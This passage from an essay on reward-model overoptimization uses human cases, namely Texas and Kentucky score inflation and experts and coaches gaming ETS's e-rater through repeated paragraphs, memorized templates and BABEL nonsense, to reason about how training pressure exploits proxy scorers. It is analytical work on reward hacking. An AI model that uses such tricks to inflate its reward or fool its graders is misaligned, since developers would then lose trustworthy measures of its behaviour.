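RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (2000) repeated the comparison for the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). The researchers became suspicious when TAAS scores in a small sample of schools had an unusual relationship with scores on tests they had given there. Across the state, TAAS scores rose much more than NAEP scores. The gap between White students and students of color narrowed on TAAS but not on NAEP. Score inflation had therefore changed the comparison between groups as well as the average.

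The choice of statistic can distort an audit. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, point out that many comparisons of state tests with NAEP depend on arbitrary cut scores or score scales. If every pupil improves by 0.2 standard deviations, the share above a cut-off at the old average rises from 50% to 58%, but the share above a cut-off two standard deviations higher rises only from 2.3% to 3.6%. Two tests with different cut-offs could therefore show different gains for the same progress. Thiessen, Magda and Ho recommend nonparametric methods, which use the order of scores, such as the chance that a randomly chosen pupil from the later year outscores one from the earlier year. These methods suit reward models, whose scales also depend on how developers built them.

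An audit also doesn't show why scores are inflated. A critic writing for Nonpartisan Education argues that experiments have found only modest effects of coaching, and blames large inflation on lax test security. A less predictable test would address teaching to the format, but if schools have seen the questions in advance, the remedy is to keep the test secret.

Kentucky replaced KIRIS in 1998. Education Week (2001) reported that the new system added nationally normed sections, relied less on performance assessments and moved some subjects to other grades. An adviser to the state called a direct comparison with KIRIS "fraught with problems". Scores from before and after a reward model is retrained are hard to compare directly for the same reason.

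### Writers against e-rater

The human case closest to a reward model is e-rater, the essay scorer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). It measures features of an essay's language and combines them into a score that imitates human readers' marks. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited writing experts to write essays for the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE) that e-rater would score higher or lower than they deserved. The experts first received detailed information about how e-rater worked. Two trained readers also scored the essays, and their scores served as the gold reward.

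The experts were better at getting undeserved high scores than undeserved low ones. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) reports in a bibliography on machine scoring that the two readers came within one point of each other on 92% of the essays, while e-rater and the readers did so on 65%. One trick, repeating the same paragraphs over and over, earned the top score.

These percentages don't measure e-rater's accuracy on ordinary essays, because the writers were trying to find its worst cases. They do show the difference between selection and intervention. A small number of informed people found a flaw that a check on thousands of real essays would probably have missed, because hardly any normal candidates hand in essays made of repeated paragraphs.

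ETS used the results to repair e-rater. Powers and colleagues reported in a 2014 summary that later versions flag essays of this kind. Les Perelman, who built a program called BABEL that generates impressive-sounding nonsense, doubts that flags are enough. ETS researchers had taught e-rater to recognize BABEL's essays, but in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* Perelman objects that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, since no candidate could use BABEL during an exam. He argues that newer versions still reward complex nonsense because e-rater still adds up proxies for good writing. Lamparth and colleagues similarly found that a length penalty moved a reward model's bias to other features.

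Actual candidates use simpler tricks. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses* (2025) describes test takers who memorize an all-purpose essay for high-stakes English tests and insert the topic. One template in the paper opens with a conspicuous trend of today's world and "a colossal upsurge". TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, quotes Perelman on an ETS finding that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China higher than human readers did. The average gap was more than half a point, or 0.60 standard deviations, and Perelman attributes it to coaching. If the human readers judged the essays fairly, the gap is an intercept shift for one group of writers, and it is large for a test scored out of six.

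Examiners can look for such weaknesses in advance. Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, argue that testing programs need to investigate how susceptible an automated scorer is to gaming, such as repeating text or adding keywords. Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems*, trained automated graders on examples of gaming and found that they became much harder to fool, especially when several graders voted. This is the closest that evidence from human testing comes to predicting a failure, and it covers only the tricks that somebody thought to try.

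### How much pressure people can apply

People are weak optimizers compared with a training run. A candidate takes an exam once or a few times, seldom knows the scoring rule, and can change only some of their answers in the time available. Training can query a reward model millions of times and adjust the policy after each batch.

The sizes of the gains suggest that the human cases involve mild selection pressure. With normally distributed rewards, keeping the better of two responses raises the average reward by 0.56 standard deviations, about twice the average gain from retaking an ability test. The largest gap between applicants and non-applicants in Anglim and colleagues' study was 1.06 standard deviations, about the gain from keeping the best of four responses. The comparison is rough because the human figures are based on differences between people, while the reward figures are based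 on differences between responses to a prompt. Still, most of the human evidence comes from a range of pressure in which experiments with gold rewards also find little harm.

Institutions, as well as individual candidates, optimize for test scores. Coaching companies see the results of many students over many years, keep the templates that work and sell them to the next group. Kentucky's schools had several years of feedback on one test. These searches are slow, but they resemble training more than a single applicant's exaggeration does, and they produced some of the larger distortions. The e-rater experts had little feedback but knew the scoring method, which suggests that knowledge of the evaluator can partly replace many attempts.

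Human examiners can also protect a test by writing new questions each year. Hausknecht and colleagues found smaller practice gains when candidates took a different form of the test. Developers often give up this protection by keeping the reward model frozen throughout a training run, which is like giving the same form every time.
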